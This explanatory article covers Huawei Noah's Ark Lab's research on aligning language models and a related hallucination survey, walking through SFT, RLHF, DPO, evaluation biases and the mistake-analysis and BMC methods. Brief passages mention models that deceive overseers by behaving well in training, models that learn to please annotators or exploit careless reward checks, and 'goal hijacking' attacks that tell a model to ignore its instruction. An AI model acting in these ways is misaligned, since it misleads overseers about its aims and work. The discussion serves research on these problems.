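# Huawei Noah's Ark Lab's research on aligning large language models and on hallucination

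## The laboratory, its papers and the basic training steps

Huawei Noah's Ark Lab is the artificial intelligence research laboratory of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company. Part of its work concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then produce text one word or word fragment at a time. After this initial training, a model may ignore what a user asks for, and it may produce falsehoods in fluent, confident prose. Researchers call these falsehoods *hallucinations*, and they call the further training that turns the model into a useful assistant *alignment*.

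The computer scientist Qiang Yang set up the laboratory in 2012, according to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where he was a professor. An anonymous directory page, labindex's *Huawei*, places it within the 2012 Laboratories, which KrASIA's *Huawei doubles down on AI research* (2025) describes as Huawei's research and development arm. The placement is probably correct, but the source is weak. The laboratory's position in 2026 is unsettled. Wang Yunhe, who became director in March 2025 and also led work on Huawei's Pangu language models, confirmed his resignation on 28 March 2026, as Li (2026) reports in *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding*. The laboratory's former chief researcher, Han Kai, is now chief technology officer of Wang's start-up, and Li names no successor as director. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, had already taken over responsibility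 for Pangu in autumn 2025, according to Digitimes' *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit*.

Before these changes, in July 2025, outside developers alleged that the parameters of one Pangu model were suspiciously similar to those of Alibaba's Qwen models. The laboratory denied this, stating that its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Li reports that Wang told colleagues Pangu was not built entirely from scratch, but that its open-source components came from public communities and complied with the rules. The dispute has no direct bearing on the laboratory's alignment papers.

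### Who wrote what

The laboratory's strongest contribution to the alignment literature is a survey, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which reviews how developers collect training data, train models on it and evaluate the result. Its nine authors, Wenyong Huang, Xin Jiang, Liangyou Li, Qun Liu, Fei Mi, Lifeng Shang, Yufei Wang, Xingshan Zeng and Wanjun Zhong, all give Huawei Noah's Ark Lab as their affiliation. They released the survey as a preprint. Members of the laboratory have also worked with university partners on new training methods, including one that trains models on analysed mistakes and another that uses more closely matched pairs of responses.

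*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which usually appears alongside this work, classifies the kinds of false output, their causes and the remedies. The 58-page article was published in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*, a computer science journal. Eight of its eleven authors, including the first and corresponding authors, work at the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university in northeastern China: Lei Huang, Weitao Ma, Weihong Zhong, Zhangyin Feng, Haotian Wang, Xiaocheng Feng, Bing Qin and Ting Liu. The other three, Weijiang Yu, Qianglong Chen and Weihua Peng, list their affiliation only as "Huawei Inc.", without naming Noah's Ark Lab.

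A Huawei affiliation is not enough to make this survey a Noah's Ark paper, because other parts of the company also worked on language models. Huawei Cloud, for instance, had its own Pangu departments until a reorganisation in August 2025 merged them into other units, according to Securities Times' *华为90后“盘古少帅”王云鹤开启创业，新公司天使轮估值达1亿美元*, a Chinese-language article on Wang's start-up. All three Huawei authors use private e-mail accounts, which don't identify their unit, and the two surveys have no author in common. The three may still have belonged to the laboratory, but nothing on the paper shows it. "The Harbin–Huawei survey" is therefore the more accurate name, and credit for it belongs mainly to Harbin.

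### From completing text to answering a request

Both surveys assume familiarity with a sequence of training steps, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a user types, "How many moons does Mars have? Answer in one sentence." A good response would be "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos."

Training starts with **pre-training**, in which developers run the model over an enormous collection of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeated over enough text, these adjustments give the model grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. For example, a model trained on astronomy pages will assign a high probability to "Phobos"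 after "the two moons of Mars are".

Continuing a request, unlike continuing an encyclopedia entry, may not produce the information the user wants. On many web pages one quiz question follows another, so the pre-trained model might well continue the Mars request with "How many moons does Jupiter have?" This is a reasonable prediction of text, but it doesn't answer the user. Huang and colleagues describe pre-trained models as "completion machines" because these models were trained to continue text, while the user wants a response.

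**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) narrows that gap. Developers collect *instruction data*, which pairs requests with good responses, and train the model further to reproduce the responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. One item might pair the Mars request with the one-sentence answer above. After training on many thousands of such items, the model tends to answer requests in general, including kinds that were not in the data.

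How well a model follows instructions depends heavily on its training data. Wang and colleagues recount that early instruction data came mostly from existing language-processing tests, which researchers rewrote as requests using templates. Real users' requests are more varied and complicated than those tests, and models trained this way often handled them poorly. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, then fine-tuned models on instructions annotated by a diverse group of people, and the models improved markedly.

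SFT trains the model to copy the response in the data. "Two: Phobos and Deimos" would serve the user just as well as the longer sentence, but that training item does not show that the two are equally good, or which responses the model should avoid. More data of the same kind does not fully fix this. To teach the model that one answer is better than another, developers need data that contains a comparison.

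**Preference pairs** supply it. The model might produce two responses to the Mars request. One is the sentence about Phobos and Deimos, and the other is "Mars is the fourth planet from the Sun. It has two moons, which are both quite small." The second response is accurate, but it breaks the one-sentence limit and leaves out the moons' names. A human annotator, or in some projects another language model acting as a judge, marks the first response as winning and the second as losing. Choosing between two answers is usually quicker than writing a good one, which is much of the appeal. But the mark carries little information, because it does not show whether the annotator objected to the length, the missing names or the irrelevant opening about the Sun.

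Annotators cannot read everything a model might produce, so developers often train a **reward model** to stand in for them. This is typically a language model altered to output a single number in place of text. During training it receives preference pairs, and the training program adjusts it so that the winning response scores higher than the losing one. A score of 3 means nothing alone; what counts is the gap between the scores of two responses to the same request. Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no person has ever judged. (Huang and colleagues use the term "preference model" for the same device.)

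In **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF), the language model responds to a request and the reward model scores the response. A learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization, then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Over many rounds of new responses, the model moves towards answers like the one-sentence reply. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model, because otherwise the model can learn to produce odd text that happens to score well.

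The penalty helps, but the reward model still only approximates human judgment. If annotators tended to favour more detailed answers, it will probably score such answers highly, including ones padded with unrequested detail. RLHF is also awkward to run. Wang and colleagues note that good data is expensive and slow to collect, and that reinforcement learning is often unstable.

Researchers at Stanford University introduced **direct preference optimization** (DPO) in 2023. They showed that, under certain assumptions about how preferences relate to scores, a single training step on preference pairs can replace the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Developers start with the fine-tuned model and keep an unchanged copy for reference. For each pair, the training program calculates how probable the winning and losing responses are under both the current model and the copy. It then adjusts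 the current model to raise the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one, using the copy as the baseline. In the Mars example, the sentence naming the moons becomes more likely relative to the rambling one. The language model need not generate any new text during training.

This makes DPO simpler than RLHF and means it takes less computation, but it depends heavily on the pairs. In its basic form it uses a fixed set of responses, so the data will not include faults that appear only as the model changes. Training widens the gap between the two responses, so the winning response can even become less probable, as long as the losing one falls further. When two responses differ in half a dozen ways, as the Mars pair nearly does, the training signal does not clearly show which difference mattered.

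### Where hallucination comes in

Now suppose the model answers, "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos, which Galileo discovered in 1610." This answers the question in a single sentence, but the claim about Galileo is wrong, because the American astronomer Asaph Hall discovered both moons in 1877. The error is easy to miss because Galileo did find moons in 1610, around Jupiter.

This is a hallucination, meaning plausible output that is false, is unsupported, or departs from what the user asked or supplied. Huang and colleagues trace the word to pathology and psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there. Researchers on text generation borrowed it for output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to a source document, such as a summary containing a claim that is not in the original. That definition is too narrow for chatbots, because people now ask them questions without supplying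 a source document. Huang and colleagues therefore separate *factuality* hallucinations, which conflict with the facts or cannot be verified, from *faithfulness* hallucinations, which depart from the user's instruction, the supplied text or the model's own reasoning. The Galileo sentence is a factuality hallucination. If the user had pasted in a passage crediting Hall and asked for a summary, it would have been a faithfulness hallucination as well.

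None of the training steps above checks directly whether a statement is true. Pre-training favours likely text, and true statements are often likely, which is why models get so much right. SFT favours responses like those in its data. Preference training favours whatever annotators chose, and an annotator in a hurry may well pick the Galileo answer over the plain one because it seems better informed. A developer can do all of these steps well and still end up with a model that makes things up. Wang and colleagues list invented facts among the problems that alignment is meant to address, alongside misunderstood instructions and biased content, so the two surveys are worth reading together, whatever one decides about the authorship.

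### Two meanings of "alignment"

Wang and colleagues use "alignment" to mean getting models to understand instructions and meet human expectations. Huang and colleagues use the word in much the same way when they describe RLHF. In this sense, a model is better aligned if it follows requests more reliably and people prefer its responses. Both are properties of the model's output, which researchers can measure roughly by collecting responses and having someone judge them.

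Other researchers, especially those who worry about much more capable systems, use "alignment" more broadly. They ask what goals, if any, a model has acquired in training, whether those goals match what its developers intended, and whether people could still correct or stop the model if they did not. Good output is weaker evidence of alignment in this sense. Training might dispose one model to give accurate answers and another to give whatever answers annotators will approve of. If the annotators know astronomy, both models will answer questions about Mars correctly and earn the same scores. Their answers would differ only on questions where the annotators are mistaken or cannot check, and those cases matter most to these researchers.

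The two research programmes are related. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped to develop learning from human preferences in 2017, partly with the long-run problem in mind, and a model that ignores plain instructions would be a bad start on either definition. But a higher preference score is evidence about how a model responds to the kinds of request tested, and little evidence of what it would do where nobody can judge the result. The Huawei papers are mostly about the narrower of the two subjects.

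## Choosing data, training and evaluating: the 2023 alignment survey

To turn a pre-trained model into an assistant, a team has to choose training data, then a training method, then a way to evaluate the result. Wang and colleagues' survey follows that order. They wrote it in mid-2023, when many groups were fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA models, and much of it is about doing this cheaply. It is still a useful overview of the options, but several details are wrong, and a practitioner who copied its numbers or formulas directly could introduce errors.

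### Where the instructions come from

Converting existing language tests is the cheapest way to produce instructions. An annotator writes a template with gaps, and a program fills the gaps from the test. In one example from the survey, the filled template asks whether the premise that a church choir is singing joyous songs implies the hypothesis that the church has cracks in the ceiling. The right answer is "Maybe". A handful of templates can turn a large test into thousands of training items, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that such items improve reasoning when developers mix them with chat-style data.

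Hand-written instructions are closer to what users want, but they take people time to write. The software company Databricks collected 15,000 from its own employees and told them not to copy from the web or from AI systems. The OpenAssistant project recruited more than 13,000 annotators, who wrote over 10,000 dialogues and ranked the replies, so the collection can be used for both SFT and preference training.

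Self-Instruct reduces the cost by having a language model write most of the data. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, ran the following loop on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. (Their first author, Yizhong Wang, is not the Yufei Wang of the Huawei survey.)

1. Draw eight instructions from a pool that starts with 175 hand-written tasks. Six of the eight are hand-written and two come from the model's earlier output.
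2. Show these to the model as examples and have it write new instructions.
3. Have the model decide whether each new task is a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of answers.
4. Have the model write an input and an output for each task. For classification tasks it writes the answer first, because otherwise the examples lean towards one answer. For instance, given the task of detecting grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences that had none.
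5. Throw out instructions that overlap too much with existing ones, that mention images or graphs, or that are malformed. Add the rest to the pool and start again.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. When one of the researchers checked a random 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. Training GPT-3 on the data still raised its score for overlap with reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks. Before this training, GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text without stopping, so much of the gain may have come from learning what an answer looks like.

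Wang and colleagues misreport this experiment in two places. They name ChatGPT as the model that generated the instructions, but it was plain GPT-3. This matters because the experiment showed that a model could improve by training on data it had written itself, with no stronger teacher. They also write that the resulting model beat models trained on converted benchmarks, both on SuperNI and on user-style requests. On SuperNI, it did beat GPT-3 trained on one such collection, which scored 37.9, but it lost clearly to GPT-3 trained on SuperNI's own training tasks, which scored 49.5. Training GPT-3 on both those tasks and the generated data worked best, at 51.6.

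### How many instructions are enough

The survey gives three figures for data quantity: about 8,000 instructions, 6,000, and the best 9,000 of the 52,000 in Alpaca, a dataset that Stanford researchers made with a version of Self-Instruct. The experiments behind these figures measured different things, so the figures are not estimates of the same quantity.

The first figure comes from *Becoming self-instruct*, by AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and used a classifier to measure how often the output looked like an answer rather than a continuation of the prompt. The share of answer-like output levelled off at 0.9 to 0.95 after about 8,000 examples. They deliberately left quality out of the measure, so a reply crediting Galileo with discovering the moons of Mars would count as much as a correct one. Adding a short suffix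 to the prompt, without any training, raised the smaller model's share from 0.34 to 0.75. The 8,000 examples therefore make the format reliable, and a developer can get much of that effect by changing the prompt.

The figure of 6,000 is a mistake. Wang and colleagues attribute it to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which used exactly 1,000 examples, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) correctly reports. The error may come from a mix-up with the Alpaca study described below, in which roughly 6,000 filtered examples were enough to match the full dataset, but that is a guess.

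Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 250 that they wrote or edited themselves. Human raters judged its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of 300 prompts. In follow-up tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the data for quality raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to sixteen times as much data from the same source did not raise it. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that alignment mostly teaches it a style. However, the smaller model trained more stably with at least 2,000 examples, and curating the data took a lot of work. The original 1,000 examples also contained no conversations, and adding 30 dialogues raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%.

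For the third figure, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT score every Alpaca example for accuracy from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. With GPT-4 as the judge, a model trained on these beat one trained on all 52,002. It also beat a model trained on 9,000 random examples, so the filtering itself helped. Three human raters, voting on 160 prompts, gave the larger filtered model 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses. However, the filtered models did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, where the smaller one scored 38.78, against 40.86 without filtering. Training on more of the filtered examples also gave better results, with 9,000 beating 6,000 and 6,000 beating 3,000.

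These numbers are too unreliable to plan a project around, because they all come from early LLaMA models and the right amount of data depends on the model and on what the data leaves out. The evidence better supports inspecting and filtering the data before paying for more.

### What each training method optimises

SFT, the starting point for everything else, minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

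where *x* is the request and $y_t$ is the *t*-th token of the response in the data. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss; at 0.5 it adds about 0.69. The method is stable and simple, but it offers no comparison with worse responses.

RLHF adds that comparison in three steps: SFT, training a reward model on ranked responses, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which penalizes drift from the fine-tuned model. Training on the model's own fresh output is an advantage, but PPO also requires developers to tune a value model, which estimates how much reward to expect. RAFT, a simpler method in the survey, drops PPO. The model answers a batch of requests, the reward model ranks the answers, and developers run ordinary SFT on the best ones.

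DPO removes the separate reward model as well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal as RLHF, namely high reward with a penalty for drift. For any reward function, they can write down the ideal model that meets this goal. Working backwards, they express the reward in terms of that model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

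Here π is the model's probability for the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the unchanged reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The term *Z(x)* is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the request. A standard model of preferences, Bradley–Terry, uses only the difference between two rewards, so *Z(x)* cancels. This leaves

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big),$$

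averaged over all pairs. Here $d_w$ is the logarithm of the winning response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference copy, and $d_l$ is the same quantity for the losing response. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose training has made the winning response about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference copy, and the losing response about 0.37 times as probable. The logarithms of these ratios, $d_w$ and $d_l$, are +2 and −1. If β is 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, σ(0.3) is about 0.574, and the loss is about 0.554. The loss was 0.693 before training, when the margin was zero, so the model has improved on this pair.

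Wang and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, which turns 0.554 into −0.554. If the two ratios are swapped, so that the model favours the losing response, the correct loss rises to 0.854 but the printed version falls to −0.854. A program that minimised the printed formula would therefore push the model towards the worse answer without limit. The omission is almost certainly a slip, because Wang and colleagues label the formula as a loss, and their formulas for SFT and ranking, which use the same label, both have the minus sign. The printed expression would be correct as something to maximise, which is how *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes it, and Wang and colleagues do call theirs a "training objective". *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) prints the loss with the minus sign.

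Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF in sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, but they tested only models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Some datasets rank several responses to the same request. Preference Ranking Optimization uses the whole ranking by training the model to favour the best response over all the others, then the second-best over those below it, and so on. A related method, RRHF, combines a ranking loss with the SFT loss, which its developers found more effective than a drift penalty for a 7-billion-parameter model. An earlier study of models with up to 2 billion parameters had found the drift penalty better. Wang and colleagues infer that models of different sizes need different ranking strategies. This inference is too strong, because the earlier study also differed in simulating human preferences with an automatic similarity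 score, which could explain the conflicting results just as well.

Chain of Hindsight expresses the comparison between responses as text. Developers put a good and a bad response in one training text, each with a label such as "good" or "bad", and apply the loss only to the words of the responses. For the Mars question, the text would contain the rambling answer and the one-sentence answer, each with its label. After training, developers add "good" to a request to get a better response. The method needs only SFT machinery and makes use of bad responses, but it works only to the extent that the model has linked the label to the qualities annotators cared about.

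Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) makes training cheaper by changing fewer numbers, and developers can combine it with any of these losses. A layer of the network multiplies its input *x* by a large matrix $W_0$. LoRA freezes that matrix and trains two thin ones beside it:

$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, *B* and *A* together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. QLoRA, a variant, also stores the frozen matrix at low precision, which lets a developer fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte GPU. However, Wang and colleagues cite a comparison on Chinese instructions in which LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on the same data. In that comparison, moving to a larger model was a better use of resources than adding instructions.

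### Judging the result

A program can score questions with fixed answers, such as multiple-choice tests like MMLU, and can run generated code against test cases. Open-ended requests have no answer key, and human raters are slow and expensive, so by 2023 many researchers had turned to LLM judges, usually GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, nearly as often as the workers agreed with one another (82%).

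The judges have systematic faults, however. Wang and colleagues describe three:

- **Position.** GPT-4 tends to give a higher score to whichever response comes first. The remedy is to run each comparison in both orders, and to have the judge write out its reasoning before it scores.
- **Length.** Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were short or ungrammatical. They proposed separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language.
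- **Own output.** Judges favour responses that they wrote themselves. The listed remedies include worked examples of good judging and a reference answer for the judge to compare against.

Swapping the order of the replies deals with position bias directly. Chen and colleagues did this and counted their model as the winner only if it won both rounds, or won one and drew the other. The third bias is harder to deal with, because a reference answer helps where a correct answer exists but doesn't help decide which of two sound replies is better written. A judge from a different developer, or human raters on a sample, would be a more direct check.

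Even a fair judge can miss a loss of knowledge. GPT-4 and human raters both preferred the model trained on filtered Alpaca data, but that model did worse on MMLU. It makes sense to use both a judge and a knowledge benchmark, and to be suspicious when their results differ.

### The five research directions since 2023

Wang and colleagues end the survey with five directions for research: managing instruction data better, aligning models in languages other than English, comparing training methods fairly, having people and models produce data together, and having them share the work of evaluation.

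Data management has advanced, mostly through automation. *ALMA* (2024) describes a process that expanded 5,000 seed prompts into 100 million and sorted them into a million clusters. Each round of training drew one prompt from each of many clusters, so that common requests did not crowd out rare ones. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) scores the seed instructions, giving high scores to creative tasks and low scores to mechanical ones, such as sorting numbers. Neither gives a general rule for the best mixture or order of data, which was the hope expressed in the survey.

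*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) still listed alignment that works regardless of language as an unsolved problem. Some later work on data production has moved away from human involvement. *REFINE-AF* (2025) starts from the same 175 seed tasks as Self-Instruct and replaces human feedback with automated feedback, but generating 15,000 instructions took about 20 days on one GPU.

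Training methods have changed most, through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which none of the five directions covered. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable, without needing a reward model to predict human judgments. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised the approach with R1 in January 2025, and it has since become a standard stage in training models to reason, usually after SFT and often alongside preference training. Preference data is still needed for tone and taste, which no program can check, and the model may learn to exploit a carelessly designed check.

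The idea has also spread to instruction following. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) reports a reinforcement learning method that raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score to 83.0 on IFEval, a test built from requirements that a program can verify, such as a word limit. The model scored higher than SPAR-8B, which was trained with DPO, but the two may differ in much more than their training method. The survey had proposed fixed budgets, such as 10,000 instructions and five hours of training, to deal with this problem.

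The survey proposed that people and language models divide evaluation work according to their strengths. Programs have since taken over some of that work, such as checking word counts, which requires neither a person nor an LLM judge. The biases described above still apply to the rest.

### Reception and the charge of narrowness

*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, a survey from Microsoft Research Asia (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), refers readers to the Huawei survey for more detail on instruction data. It focuses on what a model should be aligned with. Yao and colleagues distinguish following instructions, satisfying preferences and holding to human values, and they argue that values should be the eventual goal. The Huawei survey covers the first two and has little on values.

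Shen, Jin and colleagues at Tianjin University are more critical in *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023). They divide the subject into *outer alignment*, choosing a training objective that matches human values, and *inner alignment*, making sure that the model actually pursues that objective. They name the Huawei survey among several reviews that concentrate on outer alignment and often overlook both inner alignment and research into how models work internally. Their own survey covers both kinds of alignment, as well as deception, where a model behaves well in training and pursues other goals once in use. It also covers *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided.

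The description is accurate, but whether it is a fault depends on what was left out. Wang and colleagues set out to review the available techniques for collecting data, training and evaluating. In 2023 there were few tested techniques against deception. Shen and colleagues concede that many proposals on inner alignment were still theoretical or only thought experiments, so a practical guide could reasonably leave them out.

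The survey's neglect of oversight is harder to excuse, because two of the methods it covers, RLHF and DPO, depend on someone being able to tell the better answer from the worse one. Wang and colleagues give people's increasing struggle to tell a model's writing from a person's as a reason to use LLM judges, but they do not ask who can check the judge when the answer is beyond the annotators too. Jiang and colleagues complain that alignment surveys in general pay too little attention to how developers model human preferences. That criticism applies to this survey, which gives the reward model only a single step in a list, although all of RLHF depends on it.

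## Training on analysed mistakes and on closer preference pairs

A preference pair marks one answer as worse without giving the reason, and SFT shows the model no bad answers. Members of Noah's Ark Lab and their university partners have tried two ways to supply the missing information. Mistake analysis trains a model on written explanations of what is wrong with harmful answers. BMC, short for "bridging and modeling correlations", edits each preference pair until the fault is almost the only difference between the two answers.

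### Mistake analysis

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks*, introduced mistake analysis as a way to make models safer. Two of the fourteen authors worked at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the other twelve at Noah's Ark Lab. (Their first author, Kai Chen, is not the Chen of the Alpaca filtering study.)

The researchers started from the idea that a model can often criticise an answer it should not have given. To test this, they had Alpaca, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 respond to 500 requests likely to draw harmful answers, then had each model analyse its own responses. GPT-4 rated the responses and the analyses from 1 to 10, and people checked the ratings. All three models scored higher for their analyses than for their responses.

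This evidence is weaker than it looks, because scores for answers and scores for critiques measure different things. The scores in one published example are also odd. A user asked about pushing a climbing companion off a mountain, and GPT-3.5 declined to help and suggested talking to someone trusted. This refusal scored 2. GPT-3.5 then criticised the refusal for seeming to encourage harmful behaviour, and that analysis scored 6.

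The method has four steps:

1. Collect bad answers. Some come from a dataset in which people marked the more harmful of two answers. Others come from the model itself, which the researchers deliberately steer into answering badly.
2. Warn the model that the answer may be harmful, and have it explain why.
3. Fine-tune the model to write that explanation when it sees the request and the bad answer. The training text leaves out the warning, so the model has to recognise the problem unaided. Ordinary helpful and harmless examples go into the same training run.
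4. When the model is in use, remind it to give a harmless, ethical and inoffensive answer.

In step 3 the model learns to write the critique rather than the bad answer, so it can learn from harmful text without learning to repeat it.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023 with no safety training. They trained it on 10,260 safety instructions and 52,000 ordinary ones, which were included to keep the model helpful. They then tested it on 1,523 requests that invite harmful answers. The harmless rate is the share of those requests that received a harmless answer. The helpfulness scores come from a separate set of 805 ordinary requests.

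| Training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Alpaca | 52.5% | 6.21 |
| SFT | 63.0% | 6.27 |
| RLHF | 64.1% | 6.30 |
| Chain of Hindsight, model's own bad answers | 65.7% | 6.28 |
| Mistake analysis, dataset's bad answers, own critiques | 71.0% | 6.31 |
| Mistake analysis, own bad answers, own critiques | 72.4% | 6.38 |
| Mistake analysis, own bad answers, GPT-3.5's critiques | 74.1% | 6.31 |

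GPT-4 was the judge here too, and human annotators helped to verify the results. With 1,523 requests, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than three or four percentage points, so the lead over SFT and RLHF is too large to be luck. The smaller lead of GPT-3.5's critiques over Alpaca's own could be luck. This is encouraging for the method because it suggests that a weak model can write critiques about as useful as those of a much stronger one.

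Chen and colleagues do not say whether the models trained by SFT and RLHF also received the step 4 reminder. If they did not, some of the gain could come from the reminder rather than the training. In one ablation, an experiment that removes or changes part of a method, the researchers left the warning out of step 2. The resulting critiques were poor, and training on them gave a harmless rate of 63.3%, almost exactly the SFT figure. That model presumably received the reminder, as the settings were otherwise the same, so the reminder alone probably does not explain the nine-point gain. However, the poor critiques might have cancelled out a benefit from the reminder. Testing the SFT model with the reminder would have settled the question.

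The same ablation casts doubt on Alpaca's original ability to recognise harmful answers. Without the warning, Alpaca responded to an answer that gave out a private individual's home address by writing only that the answer was correct. With the warning, it explained that disclosing the address could put the man in danger. In a separate test of labelling answers as harmful or harmless, the original Alpaca was right 54.5% of the time, little better than guessing if the two labels are equally common. SFT left this at 54.9%, and mistake analysis raised it to 72.6%. Alpaca could explain a fault when told there was one, but it was bad at finding faults. The information that an answer was bad came from the dataset's labels or from the researchers, who knew they had steered the model into answering badly. Steering produced a harmful answer at most 72.2% of the time, so unless the team filtered the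 results, the model must have criticised some acceptable answers.

In another ablation, keeping the warning in the training text of step 3 lowered the harmless rate from 71.0% to 67.4%, perhaps because the model learned to associate the warning with a critique and did not have to examine the answer. A further ablation used critiques of both kinds of bad answer for each request. This doubled the amount of analysis, but the harmless rate was 71.2%, no better than with the model's own mistakes alone.

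The benefit is smaller for a model that has already had safety training. ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese–English model, began with a harmless rate of 95.3% on a broad test, and mistake analysis raised it only to 96.1%. The improvement was clearer on "goal hijacking", an attack in which the user tells the model to ignore its original instruction and do something else. Mistake analysis raised the harmless rate on these attacks from 68.4% to 85.3%, compared with 77.2% for SFT and 82.4% for the best version of Chain of Hindsight. But this part of the test had only 136 requests, so the lead over Chain of Hindsight is four answers.

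### The argument from Bayes' theorem

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why learning to criticise should improve a model's answers. Let *X* be a request, *Y* an answer and *T* a label, either harmful or harmless. Training on critiques improves *p(T|Y,X)*, the model's judgment of whether a given answer is harmful. What a developer wants to improve is *p(Y|X,T)*, the model's choice of answer when the reminder has specified the label "harmless". Bayes' theorem connects the two:

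$$p(T \mid Y,X) = \frac{p(Y \mid X,T)\,p(T \mid X)}{p(Y \mid X)}.$$

Chen and colleagues simplify this to *p(T|Y,X)* ∝ *p(Y|X,T)*, assuming that the request is independent of the label and that *p(Y|X)* stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. The independence assumption is implausible, because a request for help with a kidnapping is much more likely to receive a harmful answer than a question about the moons of Mars. The safety requests are in the dataset for that reason.

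The argument does not need independence, because *p(T|X)* can differ between requests as long as training does not change it for any given request. Suppose a model gives a certain bad answer with probability 0.01, and half its answers to that request are harmless, so *p*(harmless|*X*) is 0.5. Before training, it assigns a probability of 0.4 to the bad answer being harmless. The theorem then gives the probability of this answer under the reminder as 0.4 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.008. If training on critiques lowers the 0.4 to 0.1 and does not change the other two numbers, the probability falls to 0.002, a quarter of what it was.

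Even this weaker assumption can fail, because *p(T|X)* is the average of the model's judgments over all the answers it might give. If training made the model rate both good and bad answers as less likely to be harmless, by the same factor, *p(T|X)* would fall by that factor too. The two changes would cancel, and the reminded model would answer exactly as before. This is a real risk because all the added critiques concern answers presented as bad. The higher labelling accuracy suggests that the model did learn to tell good answers from bad ones, unless most of the answers in that test were harmful.

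A more basic problem is that Chen and colleagues assume, without saying so, that the model's probabilities all belong to a single joint distribution over requests, answers and labels. Bayes' theorem only relates probabilities that do. A language model's may not, because it computes the probability of a critique from one prompt and the probability of an answer from another, and nothing in its training forces the two to agree. A model could therefore learn to critique answers very well and still answer as it did before.

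Chen and colleagues present the gain in labelling accuracy as verification of their formula, but it tests only the critic's side. A direct test would compare the model's answers with and without the reminder. In the example above, the theorem implies that the reminder cuts the probability of the bad answer from 0.01 to 0.002, and a researcher could measure whether it does. Judging answers and producing them rely on the same parameters, so some transfer from one to the other is plausible, but the evidence for it is the 72.4% figure rather than the theorem.

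### Closer preference pairs

BMC addresses DPO's difficulty in learning from preference pairs whose answers differ in many ways at once. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) attribute this difficulty to the fact that developers usually make the pairs from answers written separately. Seven of the ten authors worked at Noah's Ark Lab. Yuxin Jiang, the first author, did part of the work as an intern there while studying at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

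In the first phase, a strong language model receives both answers and changes the losing one as little as possible to make it as good as the winning one. Suppose the winning answer is "Phobos and Deimos are the moons that orbit Mars" and the losing one is "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Titan." The rewritten answer would be "Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos." Training then uses the rewritten answer as the winner and the original losing answer as the loser, so the two differ only in the incorrect name.

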